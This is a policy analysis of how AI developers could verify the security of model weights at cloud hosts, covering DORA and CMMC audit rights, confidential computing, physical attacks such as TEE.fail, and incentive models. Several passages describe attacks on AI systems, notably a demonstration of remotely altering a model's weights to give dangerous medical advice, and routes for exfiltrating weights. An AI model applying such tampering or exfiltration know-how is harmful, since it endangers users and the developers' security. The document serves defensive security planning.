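The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its strictest terms cover services that support a "critical or important" function. Under Article 30, the contract for such a service must give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The provider may not use its other contracts or internal policies to limit those rights in practice. It must cooperate during visits, let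 inspectors copy important documents on site, and take part in the firm's penetration tests.

Under Article 30, the contract must also say which countries or regions will hold the data, and the provider must warn the bank before moving it. The contract must say whether the provider can subcontract a critical service and on what conditions. A developer would want both terms for its weights, since a copy moved to a new building is no longer in the place the assessor inspected.

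Article 28 requires a bank to decide in advance how often to audit and which areas to cover, and to make sure its auditors have the skills for complex technology. The bank must be able to end the contract if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the provider protects confidential data. It also needs a tested plan for moving the service elsewhere without disrupting its business.

DORA sets no deadline for repairing a security fault, so a bank has to negotiate one with its cloud provider. DORA also lets them agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights.

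The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) explains when a bank can use something other than its own audit. It may join other customers in a pooled audit, or use certificates and the provider's audit reports where appropriate. But it may not rely on certificates and reports alone over time, and it can use them only if it meets eight conditions. Among other things, the bank must:

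- check that they cover the systems and controls it considers most important
- be satisfied with the auditor's competence
- make sure that the auditor tested whether the controls work
- have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope
- keep the right to carry out its own audits and pooled ones

Developers could adopt these conditions almost unchanged. For example, they could accept a host's FedRAMP package for routine controls, then use their right to widen the audit's scope to include two-person approval for copying weights.

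DORA resembles a deployment condition in that a bank must assess, before signing, whether the provider agrees to terms that make on-site audits possible. But the bank can rely on a certificate when it moves its data and audit the site later, whereas the model clause set out earlier would keep the weights off a site until an assessor had reported.

A legal right to audit does not guarantee that customers learn much. Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, notes that customers of cloud software often still have limited visibility into their providers' controls and dependencies. A small bank may have the same audit rights as a large one but lack the staff to use them.

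Pooled audits help with this. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, formed by European financial firms, has audited Amazon, Google and Microsoft on behalf of its members, so all three hosts at the centre of the dispute over Claude have accepted a joint audit by customers. However, those auditors were checking the protection of banks' data and continuity of service rather than trying to steal model weights.

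### Supervisors who can enter the building

DORA also lets European regulators directly supervise the most important technology suppliers. The authorities used financial firms' registers of contracts to identify these suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published a list of 19 on November 18, 2025. PwC Legal lists AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with the data centre operators Equinix and InterXion. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* also includes Oracle, a large host for OpenAI. None of the specialist AI clouds is on the list.

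A provider's supervisor, called its lead overseer, can demand contracts and audit reports, enter its premises and seal records. If the provider refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. National regulators can also require banks to end their contracts with a provider that opposes an inspection.

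The overseer has less power to make the provider act on an inspection's findings. It issues recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not. The daily fines apply to refusing information, inspections or follow-up reports, but not to rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the service until the provider has dealt with the risks. Such an order has roughly the effect of a deployment condition, except that it follows an inspection instead of blocking use until one is done.

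These powers are weaker outside Europe. An overseer can order an inspection of an Amazon data centre in Ireland, but it can inspect one in Virginia only if Amazon consents and the US authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. Any European law on model weights would have the same difficulty, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep much of their computing power in the United States.

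So far, oversight has produced little that outsiders can judge. PwC Legal (2026) describes draft plans for 2026, new joint examination teams and preparations to charge the providers fees, with the European Banking Authority as lead overseer for all 19. No finding about a particular cloud provider appears to be public. That could mean the providers are cooperating, because the overseer must normally publish any fine it imposes, and must also name a provider that fails to respond to a recommendation or does not adequately explain rejecting one.

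The incident figures also don't yet show whether the law works, because they cover the first year of common reporting and there is no earlier figure to compare them with. A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* gives a total of 3,383 major incidents in European finance, nearly a third of which began with failures at third parties. The direct harm was generally limited.

DORA could reach AI developers too. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators raised the possibility at a conference in Paris on December 2. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), an official in charge of the oversight said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody set a timetable. Under DORA, a company can apply for designation and must receive a decision within six months.

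A designated developer would have to hand over its hosting contracts if the overseer asked. The overseer could also recommend against new subcontracting that threatened financial stability. But the overseer's job is to protect banks and their customers. The theft of Claude's weights might not interrupt any bank's service, so the overseer could reasonably focus on outages. Its power to examine the physical security of data centres would still be useful, and a developer could ask a host to show the developer's assessor whatever the host had shown the overseer.

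### Duties that pass down the chain

American defence contracting relies on certification rather than inspections by customers. Under the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, a company cannot win a covered contract without the required certificate or self-assessment. Level 2, for sensitive but unclassified information, has 110 requirements. If the main contractor needs an outside assessment at that level, so does every subcontractor, at any tier, that handles the same kind of information for the contract.

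The Pentagon started applying CMMC to new contracts on November 10, 2025, mainly through self-assessment. Under its rules, the second phase starts on November 10, 2026, when Level 2 contracts will generally require an outside assessor. Level 3, which covers information that state-backed groups are likely to target, follows a year later, and the scheme takes full effect in November 2028.

The evidence on compliance supports the move to outside assessors. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a contractor that had scored its own security at 104 out of 110. A consultant later scored it at −142. The company had also used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure that the host met the required standard. One case doesn't show how many contractors comply, but in this one the contract's security requirement for the host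 had no effect because nobody checked whether it was met.

CMMC does not give contractors a general right to inspect their cloud providers. A provider that holds the sensitive information must meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent, so CMMC's assurance about clouds has the same limits as that certificate. After a breach, however, the Pentagon's contract terms require the contractor to make sure that its cloud provider reports the incident, preserves copies of affected systems for at least 90 days, and gives the Pentagon access for forensic analysis.

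Developers should ask for the right to examine the evidence themselves after a breach. Fireworks AI took a month to revise its account of its first breach, and a customer with this right could have examined the evidence in the meantime. A host may also accept this more readily than routine visits, because developers could use it only when something has gone wrong.

### Who depends on whom

Legislators gave banks their audit rights, but developers would have to negotiate theirs with companies that are often their suppliers, shareholders and competitors at once. The table lists the main deals that the companies announced or the press reported in 2025, along with SpaceX's more recent deal.

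| Host | Computing deals | Investment in its customer | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, a further $250 billion; Anthropic, $30 billion | About 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon | OpenAI, $38 billion over seven years; Anthropic's main cloud provider | $8 billion in Anthropic | Yes |
| Google | Anthropic, up to a million TPUs | More than $3 billion in Anthropic | Yes |
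| Oracle | OpenAI, reportedly $300 billion over about five years | None known | No |
| SpaceX | Supplies capacity to Anthropic | None known | Yes, through xAI |

Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments in late 2026 at roughly $800 billion, more than 25 times the size of its 2025 deal with Microsoft.

Hosts have also come to depend on these customers. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts came from OpenAI. Microsoft would find a customer of that size hard to replace, and OpenAI could place its next order with another host. OpenAI can therefore ask for terms that no bank would get.

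But a developer has much less leverage when computing power is scarce. If Anthropic refuses a new data centre because the host won't admit an assessor, the host may be able to sell the same capacity to a competitor that doesn't ask for an audit. Anthropic would then lose months of growth, while the host might lose very little. A smaller developer has even less leverage, because it buys too little for a large cloud provider to rewrite its terms.

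A developer's bargaining power depends as much on timing as on size. Before signing, the developer can take its money elsewhere, but afterwards it has promised to pay for years and may have adapted its software to the host's chips, so a threat to leave is less believable. Anthropic is less locked in because it uses three large clouds and several kinds of chip, but it has to negotiate inspection separately with each host.

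European competition law may make it easier for a developer to leave a cloud provider. As of October, the EU planned to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act in November, though the decision was still a draft (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). The Act restrains large platforms from locking in their business customers. It does not let those customers inspect a data centre, and a right to switch is of limited use if every other host is full.

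Google, Amazon and Microsoft have an extra reason to keep out a developer's own staff, because the developer competes with them and its staff might learn how they build and run their systems. An independent assessor who reported only on security would largely remove that worry. Developers could also ask for an assessment together. If Anthropic and OpenAI both required the same assessor's report in their next contracts, a host that refused would have fewer other large buyers. The developers would need legal advice first, because an agreement among competitors about which suppliers to use can break competition law.

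### What hosts would say, and what they could accept

Cloud providers have long resisted inspections, arguing that one customer's auditor could see another customer's systems. The risk is real in a building where many companies share machines, networks and monitoring tools, and DORA allows other forms of assurance in response to it. Repeated visits also take up the time of the engineers who keep the site secure.

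A pooled audit deals with much of this. If five developers each used the same four hosts, separate inspections would require 20 visits, while a shared assessor would make four. The assessor could inspect the common parts of each site once, then check each developer's machines and give those results only to that developer. Banks' experience suggests that the largest cloud providers will accept such an arrangement, at least when a regulator expects it.

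A test theft is harder to pool, because a team that attacks shared systems might disrupt other customers, such as a hospital or a bank. The host could give the team separate machines that are set up like the real ones and hold only the dummy file. This would protect other customers but miss any weakness in systems that exist only in the live service. DORA requires providers to take part in tests on live systems, so hosts cannot say that such testing is impossible, though they may fairly insist on limits and the power to halt it.

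Hosts also worry that audits will reveal their defences. A report describing every camera, alarm and unrepaired flaw would help a thief, who could steal it from any developer that had a copy. This is a good reason to restrict what information leaves the site. Inspectors could read sensitive documents there and give the developer a verdict, with details only of faults that put the developer's weights at risk. The host could keep the assessor's full notes under a seal that shows if anyone has changed them.

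Inspectors would need vetting. Governments already clear people to see secret systems, and a host that serves intelligence agencies employs many people with clearances. A clearance suggests that someone can keep a secret, but not that they are independent of the host or know how to find a flaw in a chip's firmware. It may also be useless in another country. Hosts could reasonably veto an inspector for a specific security reason, as long as they could not keep rejecting inspectors until they got one they liked.

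The simplest way to protect other customers during an audit is to house the developer's systems at a separate site. Amazon has built a campus in Indiana mainly for Anthropic, and Oracle and its partners have built one in Texas for OpenAI. An inspector at such a site would see little that belongs to anyone else. But the developer usually serves its customers from ordinary cloud regions too, and even a dedicated site may depend on the host's company-wide login systems and administrators. The thieves who used a Microsoft signing key in 2023, for example, did not have to enter a data centre. An assessor would therefore also have to examine the host's central systems, where the host has the most to hide from a competitor.

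These objections justify keeping the developer's own employees out of shared sites, but not refusing every outside inspection, since the same companies already let banks and their supervisors inspect them. Existing contracts may be a bigger obstacle. A seven-year agreement signed in 2025 without an audit right runs until 2032, and the host has no duty to reopen it, yet the model clause gives existing sites only six months to produce a report. But developers keep ordering more capacity, and they could make each new order conditional on an inspection of the old sites.

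## Whether hardware can protect weights from the company that runs the servers

A developer that cannot get an inspector into a data centre might instead use chips designed to hide the weights from the host. Such chips exist and only slightly slow a model that is answering customers. If the developer sets them up well, they can stop host staff who work remotely from reading the weights. But their makers do not promise protection against someone who can open the server, so the host still needs an audit, though the chips can make it shorter.

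### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run a model on a host's servers without letting the host read the weights. (Pattern Labs has since changed its name to Irregular, the evaluator that ran Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.) The process has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and stores the encrypted file with the host.
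2. The host starts an isolated environment on one of its processors. Even the server's operating system cannot read the memory inside it. The environment contains a program for loading and running models, but no secrets yet.
3. The processor measures that program and the software beneath it, then signs a statement of the results. This is remote attestation. The statement includes a new public key that the environment has just created.
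4. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of approved programs. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only that environment can read it, and sends it over.
5. The environment decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip through an encrypted channel. The chip decrypts them in its own protected memory and runs the model.

The last step needs an AI chip with confidential-computing features of its own. If the chip lacks them, the host can attach it to the protected part of the main processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

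Whether the cloud provider can read the weights depends largely on who runs the key service. The easiest choice is the provider's own service, but the provider then has both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. A host could therefore truthfully advertise confidential computing and still be able to read a customer's weights. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account with the provider could also get the weights by editing one access rule. A developer that runs the service on its own machines avoids giving the host the means to decrypt the weights, but it has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly. The safest option is to create the key inside the isolated environment and never let it out, which RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require.

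The developer must also trust the program that handles the decrypted weights. If the host builds that program, the host could add a way to copy the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the host both read the source code, build the program separately, and check that their builds are identical. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions, because someone who controlled the server could start one with a known flaw and receive the decryption key.

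Even a perfect system of this kind protects the weights only while the model is answering requests. An unencrypted backup or an unprotected copy left over from training would defeat it. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer might keep the weights hidden from the start of training, even from its own staff.

### Which chips support it, and what it costs

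Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on its last three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. VentureBeat reports that the newest version covers a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Covering the whole rack matters because a large model runs on many chips at once, and any unprotected link between them exposes the weights.

Commercial services already use these features. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that one of its products runs models in encrypted virtual machines and that a service run by Intel checks the attestations. In June 2026 Nvidia updated a design for running a developer's private models on servers that customers own. This design also releases the key only after attestation.

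Anthropic could not adopt Nvidia's system everywhere, because it also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, reports that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Google may have added support since. If it hasn't, a developer that protected its weights on Nvidia chips but ran the same model on TPUs would still have an exposed copy.

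*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measures how much the protection slows Nvidia's H100 chip, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the slowdown on the newer B200.

| Chip and task | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| H100, answering requests | 4–8% |
| B200, answering requests, well configured | about 1–3% |
| B200, answering requests, standard software settings | 30–40% |
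| B200, training on eight chips | 10–13% |

A developer with 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 15,000 more to make up for a 13% loss. Cost is therefore a weak objection to protecting a model that serves customers, but a more serious one during training, when the weights may be on rented machines for months.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but their low overhead figure for serving agrees with Nvidia's own. They used a single server with eight chips and did not measure traffic between servers, so the overhead could be higher for the largest models. They also assumed the technology was secure and measured only its overhead.

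### Trusting the chip maker instead

Confidential computing moves much of the developer's trust from the host to the chip maker. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each chip proves its identity with a key fused into the hardware and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key, or forced Nvidia to use it, might be able to install firmware that leaked the weights and still passed every check.

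The developer also has to trust Intel or AMD, because Nvidia's system works only with a main processor that has its own confidential-computing features. It has to trust the motherboard maker too, which supplies more firmware. Somebody could also alter the hardware between the factory and the data centre, though Nertney and Mandakolathur say that vendors provide ways to detect this.

Outsiders can check little of this themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to rely on incomplete public information and the source code of only one component, and it makes educated guesses about some of the parts that could not be tested. An assessor would have the same problem without Nvidia's help, which is a good reason for a deployment condition to cover chip vendors. One thorough review of a chip's firmware could serve every developer and host that uses the chip.

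A developer worried about a rival host is still better off trusting the chip vendor instead. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large AI company and would lose a great deal if customers caught it stealing from one of them. But a flaw in its chips could expose the weights at every host at once. This option is also unavailable when the host designs the hardware. Google makes the TPUs on its own servers, so a developer that relies on them to protect its weights from Google still has to trust Google. Amazon likewise makes both Trainium and Nitro, the system that isolates customers on its machines.

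Cryptography can show that a key belonging to a genuine chip signed a statement about its software. VentureBeat argues that rack-wide encryption lets customers verify a cloud's security this way instead of relying on contracts, but the cryptography cannot rule out that someone has stolen the key or opened the server.

### Someone who can open the server

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeated some of these protections on machines they had physical access to. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on current servers and needed less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers wrote on their website, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that TEE.fail could in some cases extract secret attestation keys even from "fully updated machines in trusted status". It could also undermine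 Nvidia's attestation, so that a customer would believe a model was running under protection when it was not.

Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that a TEE.fail attacker needs control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. A criminal would have to get into a guarded building and then take over the server, while a host already owns the building and usually controls the software that manages the machine. The attack is therefore much more useful to a dishonest host, or to a few of its staff working together, than to an outsider. Habryka's argument about Claude depended on this kind of access.

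The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks:

- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protections. Intel told Goodin that dealing with them fully would add significantly to customers' costs.
- AMD takes the same position. In AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about an attack requiring access to the motherboard, it planned no fix. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes in December 2025 for another physical attack that it also considered out of scope.
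- Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections like Intel's, reduce the risk to its chips.

These replies are reasonable for a customer that trusts its cloud provider's guards, but they don't help a developer that wants protection from the provider, because the provider hires the guards. Goodin found that marketing was often less careful than the technical documents. Nvidia, for example, had claimed that its system protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

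At SL4 and SL5, RAND requires confidential computing to include protections against physical attacks, but the chip makers exclude attacks like these from what their products protect against. A host that wanted to meet SL4 would therefore have to add its own physical protections, and somebody would have to check them. Goodin lists Anthropic among the companies that overstated the protection, but the passage he quotes is Anthropic's summary of RAND's requirement, not a claim about existing chips.

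Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, also pointed out that a customer cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". The researchers suggested adding proof of location to attestation. A simpler measure is to approve particular machines. After learning of WireTap, the blockchain service Secret Network admitted only machines from a list of known, trusted operators. A developer could have an assessor record the identity of every processor at an inspected site, and release the key to the weights only to those processors. This would stop an attacker from using a compromised machine elsewhere, but not from tampering with one on the list.

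Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* describes research from 2026 that recovered users' prompts from an encrypted virtual machine without breaking the encryption. Extracting a few sentences is far easier than extracting terabytes of weights, so such attacks threaten customers' privacy more than the security of the weights.

### Firmware and unaudited chips

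Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It keeps working when the main system is off, and ordinary security software on the server cannot monitor much of what it does. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI's widely used management firmware to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The flaw let attackers bypass the controller's login.

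In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a study of attacks on the hardware and firmware that AI models run on. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that an intruder could change how a running model behaves through any of several components, including management processors, firmware and memory controllers. The server running the model was the easiest target.

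Eclypsium showed that altering a model's weights remotely could make the model more likely to predict a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack could take less than a minute without users noticing, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). Two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route.

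Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it benefits from alarm about firmware security. But Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, says Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. The study was about changing a model rather than stealing it, but an intruder with enough control to rewrite weights in a server's memory could probably read them too. The protections Nvidia cites in its reply help only if the host has switched them on, which an assessor can check.

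Memory faults are another way to damage a model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing one bit in an AI chip's memory. By August 2026, a newer attack, GPUThor, could overwhelm the error correction that had stopped earlier ones, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a research computing network. Both attacks are mainly a concern where strangers share a chip, but frontier developers usually rent whole machines.

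Osborne also warns that counterfeit chips have entered global distribution channels. A counterfeit should fail attestation because it lacks a genuine key from the maker. However, a server also contains many cheaper parts that do not support attestation, and an assessor would have to trace those through purchase and delivery records.

### Anthropic's experiments with isolation

Anthropic has been exploring another defence, which is to run its most sensitive work on machines cut off from ordinary networks. This gives a thief fewer ways to send the weights out, whatever chip the machines use. In April 2026, Anthropic began a small prototype workplace that was meant to have isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and physical security to match.

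In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible before powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the project's first deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on general security improvements. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had studied which systems would take longest to change and had begun putting the necessary controls into production.

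Anthropic's October plan to run finished models in isolated environments may be consistent with its doubts in May. Researchers constantly move code, data and experimental models around, so isolating their work would slow them down a lot. A finished model mostly receives requests and sends answers, which is easier to do through one narrow, monitored connection. Anthropic has not said that it now thinks a fully isolated research network is feasible soon.

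The experiment also provides little evidence about rented servers, because Anthropic largely set aside physical security, the part a developer can least control in another company's building. A technician at the host could still physically reach a machine that was otherwise perfectly isolated.

Anthropic's other project, "inference verification" (first called "provable inference"), checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. This defends against attackers who alter a model after training, as Eclypsium did. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a full cryptographic proof of this slows a model by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic says it changed the name because there are several ways to get high assurance, though a faster method would presumably give a weaker guarantee.

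A check that sampled 1% of answers, for example, would have a 63% chance of catching an attacker who altered 100 answers, but only a 10% chance of catching one who altered ten. A developer renting a server would also need to run the check somewhere the host could not interfere with it, and no version of the check would reveal theft of the weights.

### What an assessor would still inspect

With confidential computing and a key service outside the host's control, the host's remote administrators could no longer read the weights just by logging in, so an assessor could spend less time on them. The table shows what the assessor would still need to check.

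| Question | What the developer can learn remotely | What the assessor would check on site |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approved program running? | Yes, through attestation, if the keys are safe | Whether the protections are on at every machine that holds weights |
| Is the hardware genuine? | That the main chips hold their makers' keys | Delivery records, seals and the inside of sample servers |
| Where is the machine? | Very little | Each processor's identity against its place in the building |
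| Is the management firmware clean? | Only the parts that the chips measure | Firmware copied from sample machines, compared with the maker's version |
| Who can open the server? | Nothing | Door records, cameras, repair logs and staff vetting |
| Are there other copies of the weights? | Nothing | Backups, storage and any training systems at the site |

Opening a random sample of servers can reveal widespread tampering but will probably miss changes to only one or a few machines. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and the assessor opens 300 at random. If someone tampered with 1% of the site's servers at the factory, the assessor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If a technician altered a single server, the chance is only 3%, and altering that server, or the few that together run one copy of the model, might be enough to steal the weights.

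The assessor needs evidence of what happened between its own visits to detect an attack by the technician. Goodin describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Many ordinary repairs take at least that long, so a door record showing a short visit would prove little. The host would need to have technicians work in pairs, film every open server and seal each one afterwards. The assessor would then have to compare the seals with the repair logs and choose, without the host's help, which recordings to watch.

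## How a condition changes the incentives of developers and hosts

Paired technicians, filmed repairs and assessor visits all cost a host money. The host will pay for them only if it expects to lose more by refusing, which depends on whether it believes the developer would take its business elsewhere.

### What a host stands to lose

Suppose a host must spend $200 million to pass verification, and would lose $300 million in profit if it refused and the developer enforced its deployment condition. The host's expected loss from refusing is $300 million times the probability of enforcement, so passing is worth the money only if that probability exceeds 200/300, or two thirds. The table shows variations of this example.

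| Situation | Cost of passing | Profit at risk | Chance of enforcement that makes passing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | $200 million | $300 million | Above 67% |
| Two equal customers, same test | $200 million | $600 million | Above 33% |
| Two equal customers, different tests | $400 million | $600 million | Above 67% |
| One customer, and resale recovers half the profit | $200 million | $150 million | Never worthwhile |
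| Two customers, same test, same resale | $200 million | $300 million | Above 67% |

A second customer halves the required chance only if both accept the same test, because the host pays twice if each insists on its own. Enforcement is also more likely if developers act together, because a developer is more willing to leave a host when a competing developer has to leave too.

A host can also work out what enforcing the condition would cost the developer. If leaving the host would cost $500 million, California's penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a published framework would hardly affect the developer's decision. A host that shared Karnofsky's doubts about voluntary policies, and put the chance of enforcement at 10%, would pay for verification only if it had more than $2 billion of profit at risk, or about the profit from seven customers of this size.

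Before signing a contract, a developer can raise the host's estimate of how likely the developer is to leave after a failed audit. It can reserve capacity at another approved host, which makes leaving less expensive, and promise to publish every audit verdict, so that its customers would notice if it stayed after a failure.

### A veto for the landlord

Economists call it a hold-up when one party to a deal depends so much on the other that the other can demand better terms. Under a deployment condition, a host could block a release by refusing to admit the assessor, and could do so again each time the assessor's report expired. If a month's delay cost the developer $400 million, the host could demand almost that much to admit the assessor on time.

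SpaceX already has this kind of power over Anthropic. It rents computing clusters to Anthropic and owns xAI, a rival developer. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

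According to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (凤凰网, 2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought SpaceX could use that clause to cancel if computing power became scarce, then sign Anthropic up again at two or three times the price. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if computing power became plentiful. Musk has also written that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but it is unclear whether the contract includes that right, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). Gizmodo quotes Musk's assurance that SpaceX would offer "a reasonable off-ramp" if it needed the machines back.

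SpaceX can take machines away from Anthropic by cancelling their agreement, whether or not Anthropic has a deployment condition, but it would lose the rent. Under a deployment condition, a host could block a model by delaying an assessor and still collect rent. A developer should therefore insist that its payments stop for as long as the host keeps the assessor out.

The short notice period would also make a condition easier for Anthropic to enforce. The model clause set out earlier gives a developer 30 days to remove its model from a site that fails. Anthropic would then owe SpaceX about two more months' rent, or $6.2 billion at the full rate, for machines it could use only for less dangerous models. Leaving a host after promising it years of payments could cost far more.

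SpaceX would lose a great deal too. Cape Fear Advisors report that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the two developers' combined share above half. However, SpaceX told US securities regulators that other customers would easily take up the capacity. It had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to file the contracts. If the claim is true, SpaceX might not agree to inspection if only Anthropic demanded it, but probably would if Anthropic and Google demanded it together.

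### Someone else to blame

A developer may take less care to prevent a theft if it can point to an assessor's report afterward. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and spending $20 million a year on its own checks of a host cuts the annual risk from 4% to 1%. The checks save an average of $30 million a year, so they are worth doing. If the report lets the developer avoid half the loss by blaming the assessor, the checks save only $15 million a year, and the developer has a financial reason to stop them.

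Something like this happened with GCC High, Microsoft's office software for government. Agencies that adopted it could cite FedRAMP's authorisation, FedRAMP could cite the agencies that already relied on it, and nobody had to defend the conclusion that it was safe.

A developer can already blame its host for a theft, but a deployment condition gives it a more respectable excuse, especially if the assessor depends on the host for its fees. A framework could counter this by requiring a named executive to sign a statement explaining why the assessor's report is good enough, and by holding the developer responsible for any theft, whatever the assessor found.

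### When another company's failure hurts anyway

A supplier may spend too little on security because another company's failure could ruin it however much it spends. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening stops a bomb in a bag checked in with that airline, but not one in a bag transferred from the other airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a transferred bag.

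In the worked example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 95. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb directly, and a partner that does not screen has a 20% chance of passing one on. The table gives one airline's average total cost.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline does not | 100 | 280 |

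An airline saves 5 by screening if its partner also screens. If its partner doesn't, screening leaves the airline 15 worse off, because the benefit falls from 100 to 80 while the cost stays at 95. The benefit falls because one time in five, a bomb transferred from the partner would have destroyed the airline anyway. Both airlines would prefer paying 95 each to facing expected losses of 280 each, but neither gains by screening alone.

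In general, let *p* be the chance of accepting a bomb directly, *q* the chance of receiving one from an unscreened partner, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of screening. When *pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*, either both airlines screen or neither does. With ten airlines, the example's lower limit on *c* rises only from 80 to about 82.

The model fits chains of AI suppliers well. Fireworks AI had just begun tightening its security when an intruder reached its development machines through its own cloud provider. Also, once someone has published a model's weights, a second theft of the same model does little extra harm, just as a second bomb adds no further loss in the airline example.

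It fits rival hosts less well. If a thief steals a model from Google's servers, Amazon suffers no direct loss and may even gain customers. Amazon therefore has less reason than an airline to give up on its own defences when a competitor is careless.

Kunreuther and Heal doubt that insurance and liability would solve the problem, and suggest regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association. A deployment condition that covers every site and supplier could provide some of that coordination. In the example, an airline that knows its partner must screen gets a benefit of 100 instead of 80, so it would choose to screen even without a penalty. Likewise, Fireworks would have more reason to spend on security if it knew that its cloud provider also had to pass an audit.

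Real suppliers also differ in their costs. Kunreuther and Heal found that one airline may screen alone if its costs are much lower than its partner's (at least 20 lower in this example). A large cloud company that already runs most of the controls could therefore be willing to invest first, and once enough companies have invested, the rest may find it worthwhile to follow. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to companies that differ from one another.

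### Fewer and larger hosts

Much of the cost of passing verification doesn't depend on a host's size. A bill of $200 million is 2% of revenue for a host that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $1 billion. Some small hosts would give up on verification, and developers would move to the largest clouds or build their own sites.

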